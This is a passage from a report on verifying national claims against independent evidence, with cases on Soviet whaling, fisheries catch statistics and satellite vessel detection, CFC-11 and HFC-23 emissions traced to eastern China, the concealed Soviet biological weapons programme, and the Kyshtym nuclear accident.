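In November 1993 the biologist Alexey Yablokov, an adviser to President Boris Yeltsin, described the illegal Soviet whaling to 1,500 marine mammal scientists at a conference in Texas. The editors of Berzin's memoir *The Truth About Soviet Whaling* call his speech a national confession. Other biologists then shared material they had kept. Clapham and Ivashchenko (2012) thank Yablokov, Dmitriy Tormosov, Nikolay Doroshenko and Vyacheslav Zemskiy. With their help, researchers have replaced most of the false catch figures for the Southern Hemisphere, according to *Illegal Soviet Whaling* (2016).

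The false reporting was confirmed 45 years after it began and six years after Soviet whaling ended. Insiders had known the true numbers throughout but could publish them only after the Soviet Union collapsed.

### Testing and rebuilding national totals

Most fisheries have no secret archive or single market against which to check reported catches, but researchers can still test whether a country's total is plausible. Watson and Pauly (2001), in *Systematic distortions in world fisheries catch trends*, divided the oceans into small cells and predicted the catch in each from conditions such as depth and plankton growth. The model fitted most regions well but not the waters off China, where it predicted 5.5 million tonnes for 1999 and China reported 10.1 million. Watson and Pauly blamed the incentives of officials, who compiled the statistics and were also promoted for raising production.

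China's share of the world total was so large that the error reversed the global trend. Officially, world catches had grown by about 0.33 million tonnes a year since 1988, but with the modelled figures for China, they fell by 0.36 million tonnes a year. Exaggerated totals can also do harm, because they make depleted stocks look healthy.

Watson and Pauly's estimate of the excess came from a model, which is weaker evidence than a count of fish in a market. Szuwalski and colleagues (2017), in *High fishery catches through trophic cascades in China*, offered an innocent explanation for at least part of the excess. Chinese boats had removed most of the large predators, so the small fish those predators used to eat could multiply and sustain bigger catches. After a national census, China cut its 2006 figure for wild-caught fish by about 2 million tonnes. That supports the charge of over-reporting,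 but the cut is much smaller than the excess Watson and Pauly estimated for 1999.

Pauly and Zeller (2016) argue in *Catch reconstructions reveal that global marine fisheries catches are higher than reported and declining* that official statistics tend to leave a blank where nobody collected data, and that later users read the blank as zero. Their collaborators checked the statistics of countries and territories around the world for omitted catches, such as subsistence fishing and fish that crews threw back dead. For each gap, they looked for a local study or household survey that gave a catch rate in some year, multiplied the rate by the number of fishers or people, and interpolated between the years with data. The resulting world catch peaks at 130 million tonnes in 1996, compared with 86 million in the FAO's figures, and then declines about three times as fast as the FAO's figures do.

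Ye and colleagues (2017) at the FAO objected in *Marine Policy* that part of the difference is one of definition, because the FAO's series covers landings and excludes discarded fish by design. They also questioned the reliability of totals extrapolated from scattered studies. Pauly and Zeller argued in the same journal that a rough estimate for an unmonitored fishery is closer to the truth than the zero it replaces. They are probably right about the level, since a coastal country with thousands of small boats catches some fish. The trend is less certain, because it depends on how the researchers estimated catches for the years between surveys.

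Poseidon's *Review of Studies Estimating IUU Fishing and the Methodologies Utilized* examined 44 studies and concluded that regional estimates of illegal fishing do not add up to a world total, because some overlap and others leave out whole fisheries or parts of the ocean. Most of the studies focus on industrial fleets at sea.

### Counting boats from space

Satellites provide evidence that doesn't depend on the fishing nation's paperwork. Large ships carry an Automatic Identification System (AIS) transponder, which broadcasts the ship's identity, position, course and speed by radio to prevent collisions. Satellites pick up the signals, and software can often recognise fishing from the shape of a ship's track. But a skipper can switch the transponder off, and many countries don't require one on smaller fishing boats.

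Radar satellites fill part of this gap. They send out microwaves and measure the reflections, which are strong from a metal hull, so they can find boats at night and through cloud but cannot identify them. Other satellites record lights on the sea at night, which helps find squid fleets because many squid boats attract their catch with very bright lamps.

Park, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Illuminating dark fishing fleets in North Korea*, combined all of these with detailed optical images. They found more than 900 vessels of Chinese origin fishing in North Korean waters in 2017 and more than 700 in 2018, in apparent breach of UN sanctions. They estimated that the boats caught over 164,000 t of squid in the two years, about as much as the combined catch of Japan and South Korea. The images directly support the number of boats, but the tonnage also depends on an assumption about how much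 squid such a boat catches in a day.

*Satellite mapping reveals extensive industrial activity at sea* (Paolo, Kroodsma and colleagues, 2024) compared vessels in radar images of the world's main coastal fishing areas from 2017 to 2021 with public tracking (AIS) records. Between 72 and 76% of industrial fishing vessels were missing from the public records. Those records had suggested that Asia and Europe had similar amounts of fishing, but the radar images showed about seven in ten fishing vessels in Asia and one in ten in Europe. A boat missing from the public records may still be fishing legally, since some governments track their fleets privately.

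In 2025 researchers used the same radar data to study marine protected areas. Seguin and colleagues, in *Global patterns and drivers of untracked industrial fishing in coastal marine protected areas*, detected industrial fishing vessels in nearly half of the coastal protected areas they studied. About two thirds of the vessels were missing from public tracking. Raynor and colleagues found little or no industrial fishing in areas with full or high protection. Both results can be true because many protected areas allow some industrial fishing.

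Estimating a fleet's catch from a vessel count also requires a catch rate. If 100 boats fish for 100 days and each catches between 2 and 4 t a day, they land between 20,000 and 40,000 t, and a more accurate vessel count would not narrow that range. Satellite images of a data centre are limited in the same way, because they show the building but not the amount of computation inside.

Tracking is best at detecting boats where they should not be, such as the longliners in the closed tuna grounds in 1996. It would have been much less useful against a crew that fished in an open area and logged southern bluefin as bigeye. In 2005 Japan was already asking every boat that targeted southern bluefin to carry a tracking device and report its position daily, but by Japan's own account the fleet still exceeded its allocation by 1,790 t.

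## CFC-11 production after the worldwide ban

CFC-11 (trichlorofluoromethane) is a gas that stays in the air for decades, where anyone with sensitive enough instruments can measure it. Manufacturers used it mainly as a propellant in aerosol cans and to make the bubbles in foam plastics. In the stratosphere it breaks down and releases chlorine, which destroys the ozone that shields the Earth from ultraviolet rays.

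The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty to protect the ozone layer, ended the use of CFC-11 in developed countries in 1996 and worldwide in 2010, according to the conference abstract *Rogue CFC-11 emissions from eastern China* (2020). Governments must report all their CFC production to the treaty's secretariat, and by 2010 the reported total was close to zero. The US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) measures the gas at 12 remote sites between the Arctic and the South Pole. Montzka, Dutton and colleagues used these measurements to estimate how much was entering the air in *An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11* (2018). The table shows some of their yearly figures, in thousands of tonnes.

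| Year | Production reported by governments | Emissions estimated from measurements |
|---|---:|---:|
| 1994 | 99.8 | 103.9 |
| 2002 | 31.8 | 54.4 |
| 2006 | 10.9 | 50.8 |
| 2010 | 0.4 | 51.1 |
| 2012 | 0.3 | 50.9 |
| 2014 | 0.1 | 68.9 |

Emissions can exceed production for decades without any cheating, because foam releases its gas slowly. In 2008, old foam and equipment still held about 1.4 million tonnes of CFC-11. Emissions from this store should have fallen as it emptied, but total emissions rose after 2012.

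A government can report CFC-11 production only from factories it knows about. If someone makes the chemical at an undeclared site, the national figure will be wrong even if officials compiled it honestly. Air measurements cannot show whether the officials were honest.

### Calculating emissions from concentrations

Scientists estimate emissions with a form of balance accounting that treats the atmosphere as a single store. The simplest version is a one-box model:

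ΔB = E − B/τ

B is the burden, the mass of the gas in the air, and ΔB is its change over a year. E is the year's emissions, and τ is the gas's lifetime, the average time a molecule survives before the atmosphere destroys it. Nobody has a reliable record of emissions, so scientists measure the burden, calculate the losses and solve for E.

Montzka and colleagues used a lifetime of 57.5 years for CFC-11, so the atmosphere destroys about 1.7% of the gas each year. Without emissions, the concentration would fall at that rate, but from 2002 to 2012 it fell by only 0.85% a year. The concentration averaged about 247 parts per trillion, which is roughly 6 million t of CFC-11 if the gas were evenly mixed. The atmosphere therefore destroyed about 104,000 t a year, but the total amount fell by only 51,000 t a year, so emissions must have added the other 53,000 t.

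Between mid-2015 and mid-2017 the concentration of CFC-11 in the atmosphere fell by 0.4% a year. The atmosphere then held about 5.6 million t, so the amount fell by 22,000 t a year. Chemical breakdown in the atmosphere destroyed 97,000 t a year, which gives emissions of 75,000 t a year.

The researchers' own model has separate boxes for the stratosphere and for the lower atmosphere in each hemisphere. It gives average emissions of 54,000 t a year for 2002 to 2012 and 67,000 t a year for 2014 to 2016, a rise of 13,000 t, plus or minus 5,000 t. The one-box result for the later period is higher, partly because it covers slightly different years and partly because the stratosphere holds less CFC-11 than it would if the gas were evenly mixed.

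The atmospheric lifetime of CFC-11 is uncertain, with a best estimate of 52 years and a likely range of 43 to 67. Using 52 years raises the one-box emissions for the two periods from 53,000 t and 75,000 t to 64,000 t and 85,000 t, but the increase between the periods hardly changes, at 21,000 t instead of 22,000 t. An error in the lifetime therefore distorts the level of emissions much more than the increase, which was the evidence of new production.

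### Ruling out innocent explanations

The concentration would also fall more slowly if winds carried less CFC-11 up to the stratosphere, where it is destroyed. These winds vary from year to year. Montzka and colleagues ran the recorded weather through two three-dimensional models of the atmosphere and concluded that changes in the winds might account for up to half of the apparent rise in emissions, but not all.

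The difference in CFC-11 concentration between the hemispheres supported the conclusion that emissions had risen. Most emissions come from the north, and air takes about a year to mix across the equator, so the north always has slightly more CFC-11. After 2012 the gap widened by 50%. Slower mixing could have caused this only if the exchange time had increased from 1.1 to 1.7 years, but measurements of other industrial gases suggested a change of less than 10%. In simulations with constant emissions, the gap did not widen.

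Old foam was also an unlikely source. If the production reports were accurate, the share of gas escaping from foam and equipment each year must have doubled within about 15 years. Demolishing buildings releases CFC-11, but any rise from demolition should have come first in the rich countries that used most of the gas in the 1970s, and American emissions fell between 2008 and 2014. Factories that make HCFC-22, a refrigerant, can produce some CFC-11 by accident, but the researchers expected the amounts to be small and the operators to capture most of the gas.

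The treaty still allows plants to make CFCs that they use up as raw material for other chemicals. Reported totals include this production, so it could explain the gap only if some of it went unreported. *Bayesian modeling of HFC production pipeline suggests growth in unreported CFC by-product and feedstock production* later raised that concern about CFCs in general. For CFC-11 after 2012, Montzka and colleagues considered unreported new production the most likely explanation.

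### Tracing the gas to eastern China

Air from Asia often reaches the Mauna Loa observatory in Hawaii in autumn. From 2009, concentrations there of HCFC-22 and dichloromethane, an industrial solvent, rose and fell together because both come in large quantities from eastern Asia. After 2012, CFC-11 began to rise and fall with them. Wind calculations traced the polluted samples back to eastern Asia, but Hawaii is too far away for the calculations to identify the country with confidence.

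*Increase in CFC-11 emissions from eastern China based on atmospheric observations* (Rigby, Park and colleagues, 2019) used measurements from stations much closer to the source, at Gosan in South Korea and Hateruma in Japan. Instruments there record short peaks in CFC-11 when the wind has crossed a polluting area. A computer model of the winds estimates how much each area would add to the reading if it emitted a given amount.

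Suppose the model calculates that an area emitting 1,000 t a year would raise the concentration at the station by 2 parts per trillion on a certain day. If the station records a peak 10 parts per trillion above the background that day, and the air crossed no other source, the area emits about 5,000 t a year. In practice, the air crosses many sources, so the researchers look for the map of emissions that best reproduces years of readings in changing winds.

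One estimate attributed 40 to 60% of the global rise in CFC-11 emissions to eastern mainland China. Measurements in Taiwan implied that Chinese emissions were about 7,000 t a year higher in 2014–2018 than in 2008–2011. That was 50% of the global rise, but with an uncertainty of 40 percentage points either way.

Nobody has identified the source of the rest. The Korean and Japanese stations are sensitive mainly to eastern China, where about 35% of the country's population lives, so the rest could have come from elsewhere in China or from other countries. The measurements also could not show which industry was responsible.

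Atmospheric measurements detect only gas that has escaped. Foam makers lose an estimated 17 to 50% of the CFC-11 during blowing, and the rest stays in the foam and leaks out over many years. Allowing for this, scientists estimated unreported production at 25,000 to 100,000 t a year between 2013 and 2018, considerably more than the rise in emissions.

Foam makers in eastern China may have used CFC-11 produced in the region rather than imported. Emissions of carbon tetrachloride and CFC-12 from the region were also unexpectedly high. Both are involved in making CFC-11 and can escape in the process, so *A renewed rise in global HCFC-141b emissions between 2017–2021* treats these emissions as a sign of possible local production.

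### What foam makers told supposed buyers

The Environmental Investigation Agency (EIA), a campaign group, began its own inquiry as soon as the NOAA results appeared in May 2018. On 25 June, EIA announced in *CFC-11 Production in China* (2018) that it had found several companies using the gas and had given its evidence to the Chinese government. BusinessGreen's *Mysterious emissions of banned greenhouse gas traced to Chinese factories* reports that the findings covered eight companies in four provinces and that The New York Times corroborated them.

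EIA's full report, *Blowing It* (2018), followed in July with evidence from 18 companies in ten provinces. EIA told the treaty's members that 18 of the 21 companies it surveyed had confirmed using CFC-11 as their main blowing agent. Producers and traders told EIA researchers posing as buyers that most Chinese foam makers still used the gas because it was cheaper and made better foam.

EIA's evidence about the 18 companies is stronger than its estimate that up to 70% of China's rigid foam production used CFC-11, because salespeople have little reason to confess falsely to a crime but may exaggerate how many competitors commit it. EIA's *Montreal Protocol must adapt fast to crack down on illegal ozone-killer CFCs* reports that independent laboratories later found the gas in foam samples from companies EIA had investigated. EIA calculated that use on the scale the companies described could explain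 most of the new emissions, but acknowledged that there might be other sources.

China's own investigations then found illegal production and use, according to EIA, and the country's plastics processing association started a campaign against illegal blowing agents. Inspections in late 2018 and 2019 found much less production than the atmospheric measurements implied.

Global CFC-11 emissions fell by about 18,000 t between 2018 and 2019, to 52,000 t, which was close to their average for 2008 to 2012. Emissions from eastern China fell to about 5,000 t, some 10,000 t below their average for 2014 to 2017. At Mauna Loa, CFC-11 concentrations stopped rising and falling with those of other pollutants. The drop in emissions was complete before the end of 2019, so the pandemic did not cause it.

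Publicity and enforcement probably helped reduce CFC-11 production, but the decline may have started before the NOAA paper came out. Emissions of carbon tetrachloride and CFC-12 from eastern China dropped one to two years before CFC-11 emissions did, which points to a decline in production during 2017 and 2018. The inspectors may have found little because some owners had already shut down.

If the hidden production began around 2012, the first published evidence came about six years later, in a 2018 paper. Scientists at NOAA had noticed the slowdown in CFC-11's decline earlier. Montzka, Dutton and colleagues presented it at a meeting in 2016, in *On the Uneven Decline of Atmospheric CFC-11*, but were still considering changes in the winds as an explanation. If that presentation counts as the first signal, the lag was about four years. In 2017 the same group reported in *The Continued Slowdown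 in the Decline of Atmospheric CFC-11* that the slowdown had persisted. Soon after the 2018 paper, China confirmed the evidence when it found illegal production.

It is less certain when the hidden production began. Emissions failed to fall as expected between 2002 and 2012, which could mean that some production was hidden even then. A later analysis that corrected for changes in the winds found that emissions fell by about 2% a year in that decade, so much of the discrepancy may have had a natural cause.

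An extra 13,000 t of CFC-11 raises the world's average concentration by only about half a part per trillion. NOAA's yearly averages are accurate to 0.1 or 0.2 parts per trillion, so the instruments could detect the change within a few years. Scientists needed longer to rule out weather as the cause, because its effects may last three to five years. Radioactive releases that foreign stations detect can be much easier to interpret, because some of the isotopes have no natural source.

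### HFC-23 and the reported cuts

HFC-23 is a waste gas from the manufacture of HCFC-22. Over a century, a tonne of it warms the climate as much as 12,690 tonnes of carbon dioxide, though it does not damage the ozone layer. Factories can burn it, and governments report how much they prevent from escaping.

China reported that it had cut its HFC-23 emissions by 45% in 2015, 93% in 2016 and 98% in 2017. In October 2016 India ordered its producers to destroy the gas. Stanley, Say and colleagues (2020), in *Increase in global emissions of HFC-23 despite near-total expected reductions*, calculated that these measures should have reduced global emissions by 87% between 2014 and 2017, to 2,400 t. Measurements at five remote stations instead showed that emissions had risen to a record 15,900 t in 2018.

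The one-box equation gives nearly the same answer for HFC-23, about 15,400 t emitted in 2018. The concentration that year averaged 31.1 parts per trillion and was growing by 1.1 a year, which added about 13,700 t to the air. Given the gas's lifetime of 228 years, another 1,700 t or so was destroyed in the atmosphere. Because HFC-23 lasts so long and comes mostly from HCFC-22 factories, uncertain lifetimes and old stores affect the estimate much less than they do for CFC-11.

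Stanley and colleagues considered it likely that China had not achieved its reported cuts, but they could not exclude unreported HCFC-22 production. China's figures imply about 24 kg of HFC-23 for each tonne of HCFC-22. At that rate, explaining the whole gap of 12,500 t would require some 520,000 t of unreported HCFC-22 production in 2017, more than half of the 947,000 t that countries reported. The paper puts the required amount at 4,250% of reported production, but this is probably a misplaced decimal point, because 42.5% would fit its other figures much better. Hiding that many factories would be much harder than leaving the incinerators off. The measurements could not show whether India had carried out its smaller cuts.

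Reports and measurements had agreed well in earlier years. From 2006 a United Nations scheme let factories in developing countries earn credits by destroying HFC-23 and sell those credits to richer countries. Critics objected that this rewarded factories for producing more waste gas, but measured emissions fell from 13,300 t in 2006 to 9,600 t in 2009, in line with the reports. When the scheme wound down, emissions rose more slowly than expected, reaching 14,500 t in 2014 rather than the 20,800 t calculated from reported production. Some factories had apparently continued to destroy the gas without being paid.

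## The Soviet biological weapons programme

Foreign instruments detected the extra CFC-11 because the gas spread through the atmosphere. A biological weapons laboratory normally releases nothing that can be measured from abroad, and its stock reveals little because staff can grow a small culture into a large one when needed. The Soviet Union ran a banned biological weapons programme from 1975, and Western governments learned how large it was only after one of its institute directors fled to Britain in 1989.

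The main history is *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program* by Leitenberg and Zilinskas (2012). Zilinskas (2016) explains in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* that he and Leitenberg relied on interviews with former weapons scientists, their memoirs and Russian journalism. None of the military officers who ran the programme has spoken about it, except to deny that it existed or that it was meant for attack.

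### A ban without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in April 1972 and took effect in March 1975. It forbids its members to develop, produce, stockpile, acquire, keep or transfer biological weapons. Britain proposed the treaty, and its draft also banned research and provided for on-site verification. American and Soviet negotiators dropped both provisions from the final text, according to *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (Leitenberg, 2014). In a 2019 paper from CISSM, the University of Maryland's security studies centre, Leitenberg argues that Moscow would not have accepted on-site checks before 1986 or 1987 anyway.

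A member of the Biological Weapons Convention that suspects another of cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, but the Soviet Union could have vetoed an inquiry, as Russia can today. The convention permits no biological weapons, but members may still develop vaccines and other defences, so checking compliance means finding out what a laboratory's work is for.

When the Soviet Union ratified the Biological Weapons Convention in 1975, it claimed to have no biological weapons. Under Gorbachev, it told the other members it had only a defensive programme.

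### Cover stories and compartments

The Communist Party's Central Committee had approved a massive expansion of the weapons programme at the end of 1971, a few months before the signing. Zilinskas traces the idea partly to leading biologists who wanted money for genetics and knew that a military purpose would help them get it. Officials told the scientists that the United States was secretly doing the same.

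After President Nixon ended the American programme in 1969, the FBI and the US Army used a double agent to tell Moscow that it continued in secret. They stopped in mid-1971. Leitenberg concludes that this did not affect the Soviet decision, because neither the Central Committee papers he has seen nor his interviewees mentioned it. But those papers date from 1986 to 1992 and might not record the reasons for a decision made in 1971.

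The expanded programme had 40 to 50 facilities under several ministries. Much of it belonged to Biopreparat, which the government set up in 1973 as a civilian organisation but which secretly reported to a directorate of the General Staff. Leitenberg's slides for CISSM (2013) describe the layers of cover at Biopreparat's institutes. The "open legend", for local people, was that an institute did ordinary civilian work, and about 15% of the work really was civilian. Staff with some clearance learned a "closed legend", that the institute was secretly developing defences against biological attack. Only people with the highest clearance officially knew that the work was for weapons. At Vector, an institute in Siberia, 30 of the 4,200 staff had that clearance.

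The closed legend, that the work was defensive, was probably the most useful of these lies, because defensive work was legal and explained both the secrecy and the dangerous materials. It may not have fooled many of the scientists. Igor Domaradskij, who headed Biopreparat's research council, thought only a complete novice could have failed to understand what the work was for.

Institutes used post office box numbers as addresses, and party documents called the programme "Special Problems". Two KGB departments in each institute controlled its records and communications. *Pravda* reported that the Biological Weapons Convention had taken effect but did not print its first two articles, which contain the main obligations. According to Zilinskas, the programme was classified more highly than nuclear weapons because the treaty was about to make it illegal.

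The buildings were also hard to identify as weapons plants. The Soviet Union had a large civilian industry that used microbes to make medicines and dietary supplements, so one more such plant would not have stood out in a satellite photograph. At least seven or eight plants existed mainly to start production if a major war approached, so even a visitor might have seen little activity there in peacetime.

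Estimates of the workforce depend on whom they count. Leitenberg and Zilinskas give 65,000 scientists, engineers and support staff for the whole programme, while figures for Biopreparat alone usually range from 30,000 to 40,000. The Federation of American Scientists estimates that only 1,000 to 2,000 Biopreparat scientists were experts on deadly pathogens. The workforce totals include people who did civilian work or believed the cover stories, so they are a better measure of the organisation's size than of how many people knew its purpose.

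### What Western agencies suspected

David Kelly, a British microbiologist who took part in all the later inspections, writes in the Verification Yearbook (2002) that an anthrax outbreak in Sverdlovsk in 1979 alerted Western governments, but that they made no concerted response. By the mid-1980s, he writes, American and British intelligence had an "impressive catalogue" of information suggesting that the Soviet Union had begun an offensive programme after 1975.

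The Carter and Reagan administrations sent Moscow six or seven protests about the outbreak. Soviet diplomats replied that the Americans were harming the convention and destroying détente.

Analysts could still disagree because much of the evidence also fitted a defensive programme, which would need dangerous organisms and secure laboratories. The United States had justified closing its own programme partly by arguing that biological weapons were not militarily useful, which probably made a huge Soviet investment harder to believe. The Reagan administration may also have weakened its case by accusing Moscow of making weapons from fungal toxins. According to Leitenberg's slides, the Soviet programme produced none.

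### Pasechnik's defection and Gorbachev's denials

Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain in 1989. Leitenberg dates the defection to late October and Kelly also puts it late in the year, but Zilinskas gives March. Over several months of questioning, Pasechnik described the kind of work the institutes did and its scale. The Federation of American Scientists reports that the programme was ten times larger than American or British intelligence had estimated.

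President George Bush and Prime Minister Margaret Thatcher then took up the matter themselves. Leitenberg's slides date their first joint protest to 15 May 1990, but his 2014 summary puts it in mid-March. Biopreparat and the commission that oversaw Soviet weapons projects wrote the reply. Kanatjan Alibekov, Biopreparat's deputy director, delivered it to the deputy foreign minister, Victor Karpov. Karpov told him he knew that "none of what is written here is true".

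Between May 1990 and July 1991, American and British leaders and senior officials raised the programme with Mikhail Gorbachev and his foreign minister as many as fifteen times. Gorbachev repeatedly denied it existed. The Central Committee papers, which researchers obtained in 2006, show that he knew about it. They include a May 1990 memorandum in which Lev Zaikov, the party secretary for the defence industry, described the programme to him but included some disinformation. The military also regularly lied to Gorbachev and the Politburo, the party's ruling committee, so he probably did not know everything about it.

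The same papers show that Soviet leaders had begun preparing for foreign inspectors three years before Pasechnik left. In November 1986 the Politburo discussed the programme because a planned treaty on chemical weapons would bring inspections. The Politburo planned to destroy the stockpiles and the weapon-filling lines within 18 months and keep everything else. The Ministry of Defence and Biopreparat got the deadline extended into 1990, and advanced research never stopped.

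### The visits of 1991

In 1990 Gorbachev invited American and British experts to visit Biopreparat sites. The two sides first had to agree on the sites, the length of visits, access, team size and vaccinations. Kelly writes that these negotiations gave the Soviet authorities time to clean up and prepare cover stories.

The team visited four institutes in January 1991, choosing places that Pasechnik knew well. At Obolensk, near Moscow, the hosts closed parts of the main research building and claimed that quarantine rules required it. At Koltsovo, the site of Vector, technical staff admitted to research on a dangerous virus, but senior officials then contradicted them. At Pasechnik's old institute, the hosts said the test chambers were for agricultural projects and the milling machines were for grinding salt. The visitors could not examine documents and had trouble getting permission to take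 samples.

These explanations would have been harder to challenge without a defector's description of the same rooms, because visitors who found them odd would have had little to compare them with.

The Soviet government insisted on visits in return. In December 1991 a Soviet team toured four American sites, including derelict bunkers and filling lines from before 1969, and claimed that the United States was keeping a biological weapons capability in reserve.

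### Yeltsin's admissions and Alibek's account

After the Soviet Union dissolved in December 1991, the United States pressed Boris Yeltsin, the Russian president, to acknowledge the programme. In 1992 he admitted publicly that it had existed in violation of the convention, and he told the American and British governments privately that the Soviet side had lied. On 11 April he issued a decree ending it. He had put Anatoly Kuntsevich in charge of a commission to deal with the matter. Kuntsevich was one of the officials Yeltsin promised to dismiss for their part in the programme, but Yeltsin never dismissed them. He later complained that his deputies could not find out what was happening.

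Confirmation came 17 years after the treaty took effect in 1975. The first signal may have come after four years, with the Sverdlovsk outbreak. New Paradigms Forum's *Russian Arms Control Compliance* recalls that the United States attributed the outbreak to a weapons facility. Pasechnik defected after 14 years, and an admission followed less than three years later, helped by the collapse of the Soviet Union.

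Alibekov defected to the United States in the autumn of 1992 and became known as Ken Alibek. He had run one of the largest production plants and knew more than Pasechnik about Biopreparat as a whole. He had taken part in the 1991 visits in both countries on the Soviet side, and he confirmed that his colleagues had deceived the inspectors.

Kelly found that the inspections confirmed Pasechnik's account of the sites they covered, though they produced no "smoking gun". The Central Committee papers are stronger evidence because Soviet officials wrote them for one another. They confirm the defectors' claims that an offensive programme existed and that the denials were false.

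One of Alibek's best-known claims, that the Soviet Union had intercontinental missiles designed to carry biological weapons, has not held up. Leitenberg found no evidence of them. According to his slides, Alibek did not mention them when American officials questioned him after his defection, and US intelligence does not believe they existed. Both defectors worked in the civilian half of the programme, and Zilinskas notes that even Biopreparat's managers lacked the clearance to know about high-level decisions. The defectors' accounts are therefore weakest on how the military planned to use the weapons and against whom.

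### The trilateral inspections

More defectors reported in 1992 that the work was continuing. Under American and British pressure, Russia signed a joint statement with the two countries in Moscow that September. In it, Russia admitted that the violation had lasted until March 1992 and agreed to visits to any non-military biological site at any time, subject to the protection of trade secrets. Visits to military sites were to follow.

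Russia first held an inquiry at Pasechnik's former institute in November 1992. Russian academics made up the commission, but the American and British observers ended up asking the questions. The commission found nothing improper, but the observers disagreed.

The American and British teams visited four sites in October 1993 and January 1994, according to a ministerial answer in Hansard, the record of the British Parliament. An earlier answer, in Hansard (1994), gives five, apparently because it includes the November inquiry.

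An agreed visit covered a legal entity rather than everything inside a fence. Two of the plants shared their grounds with other organisations that the teams wanted to see, but the Russians offered access to these only if the visitors gave up other sites. Even so, at three of the sites the teams found evidence of weapons work since 1975, including hardened production buildings and space for weapon-filling lines.

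On the return visits, Russian inspectors went to two sites in the United States owned by the drug company Pfizer, which feared for its trade secrets and agreed only after Vice-President Al Gore intervened. Kelly believes that the industry's anger contributed to the American decision in 2001 to reject a draft protocol that would have given the Biological Weapons Convention a verification system.

By 1994 the three governments were mostly negotiating procedures. Russia wanted agreed definitions and rules before anyone entered a military site, and demanded access to American military medical laboratories abroad. The proposed rules limited visits to two days. In October 1994 Russia gave a presentation on its past programme that fell well short of what the others expected. The last document was a letter from the Russian foreign minister in April 1996, which the United States never answered.

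Leitenberg says the Russian negotiators deliberately made the talks fail. Kelly also criticises Russia for withholding a full account, but adds that Western governments had other issues with Moscow that looked easier to settle, and that accepting reciprocal visits let Russia shift attention to American sites. Both explanations fit the record. Delay worked for Russia because the other two governments were unwilling to do much to overcome it.

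### The laboratories that stayed closed

Foreigners eventually gained access to many of the civilian facilities through American and European programmes that paid to convert them to peaceful work. But the Ministry of Defence's three main laboratories, at Kirov, Sergiyev Posad and Yekaterinburg (the former Sverdlovsk), have never opened to international inspectors. Kelly thought Biopreparat was only the periphery of the programme, so the inspections may have missed its centre.

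The convention still has no inspectors. The International Science Council's *Strengthening Compliance and Verification under the Biological Weapons Convention* (2025) recommends a new body to assess compliance through remote surveillance and proportionate on-site checks.

The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Cites Arms Control Compliance Concerns* reports that in 2022 the US State Department found that Russia, China and North Korea had failed to comply with the convention. The department's April 2025 compliance report (U.S. State Department, 2025) again has a chapter on Russia under the convention, alongside China, North Korea and Iran. Zilinskas worries about a renewed programme, partly because Vladimir Putin wrote in 2012 that future weapons would use "genetic" principles. That phrase is weak evidence, but Russia could answer the suspicion by opening the laboratories.

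Russia has withdrawn Yeltsin's admission. Since Putin became acting president in 1999, its official position has been that the Soviet Union did only the defensive research that the treaty allows.

In 2022 Russia complained to the Security Council that American-funded laboratories in Ukraine were violating the treaty. This was the first use of that procedure in the treaty's 47 years, according to Arms Control Law's *Russia's apoplexy over biological research*. The Council rejected Russia's proposal for an investigation that November. Kommersant's *Россия не получила ответов от США и Украины по теме биолабораторий* (2026) reports that Sergei Ryabkov, a Russian deputy foreign minister, still complains that neither the United States nor Ukraine has answered Moscow's questions. Ukraine denies the accusation, and the UN said in March 2022 that it had no information about any such violation.

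## Accidents that exposed Soviet secrets at Kyshtym, Sverdlovsk and Chernobyl

In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk that was part of the Soviet biological weapons programme, killing at least 66 people. The Soviet Union blamed tainted meat, and scientists could not disprove that until the 1990s. The state took almost 32 years to admit that a tank of nuclear waste had exploded near the town of Kyshtym in 1957. Radiation alarms in Sweden exposed the 1986 Chernobyl reactor accident a little over two days after it happened.

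The three accidents threatened to expose different secrets. The Kyshtym explosion happened at a hidden plutonium plant, at a time when no treaty required countries to report nuclear accidents. The anthrax deaths at Sverdlovsk pointed to a breach of the Biological Weapons Convention. The lasting secret at Chernobyl was a design fault that Soviet engineers already knew about.

### The waste tank at Kyshtym

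The Mayak plant made plutonium for Soviet bombs in a closed town that did not appear on maps, so the accident was named after Kyshtym, the nearest town that did. The plant kept its most radioactive liquid waste in steel tanks, where radioactive decay heated it. The cooling system of one tank failed and nobody repaired it. The liquid evaporated, and on 29 September 1957 the dry residue, mainly ammonium nitrate and acetates, exploded with the force of at least 70 t of TNT. About nine tenths of the radioactivity that escaped fell near the plant. The rest, some 74 petabecquerels (PBq, each equal to 10^15 radioactive decays per second), drifted 300 to 350 km to the north-east without leaving the Soviet Union.

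A regional newspaper said the glow in the sky was the northern lights. Starting a week after the accident, the authorities moved about 10,000 people out without telling them why. Some villagers waited almost two years to be moved. In 1968 the state turned the contaminated strip into a nature reserve, which gave it a harmless-sounding reason to keep people away.

Garbled reports reached the West early. In April 1958 a Copenhagen newspaper wrote of a "catastrophic accident" and linked it to Soviet weapons tests. In 1959 an Austrian newspaper reported an accident at a Soviet atomic plant.

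The first substantial account of the Kyshtym accident came from Zhores Medvedev, a Soviet biologist in exile in England. His article *Two decades of dissidence* (Medvedev, 1976) was about how Soviet scientists came to oppose the government, and it gave the accident only a few paragraphs. He wrote that buried reactor waste had overheated and erupted like a volcano, that winds had carried the dust for hundreds of miles, and that hundreds of people had died. He wrongly dated the explosion to 1958, placed it near the wrong town, and attributed it to nuclear reactions when it was chemical. Sir John Hill, the head of Britain's Atomic Energy Authority, called the story "rubbish".

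Lev Tumerman, a Soviet scientist who had emigrated to Israel, then wrote to newspapers about a drive he had taken through the area around 1960. He saw a road sign with instructions to cross the next 20 or 30 km at top speed without stopping. He saw chimneys of destroyed houses but no fields, herds or people. In letters to researchers, he distinguished what he had seen from what local people had told him, that a plant near Kyshtym had exploded.

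### Reading the ecology journals

Medvedev answered his critics with evidence from the Soviet Union's own scientific journals. He reasoned that ecologists would have used such a large contaminated area for research. Their papers reported how radioactive strontium moved through lakes, soil and animals but left out the location. Medvedev worked out the region from the plants and animals they mentioned. The lakes and herds were also far larger than anyone would contaminate for an experiment.

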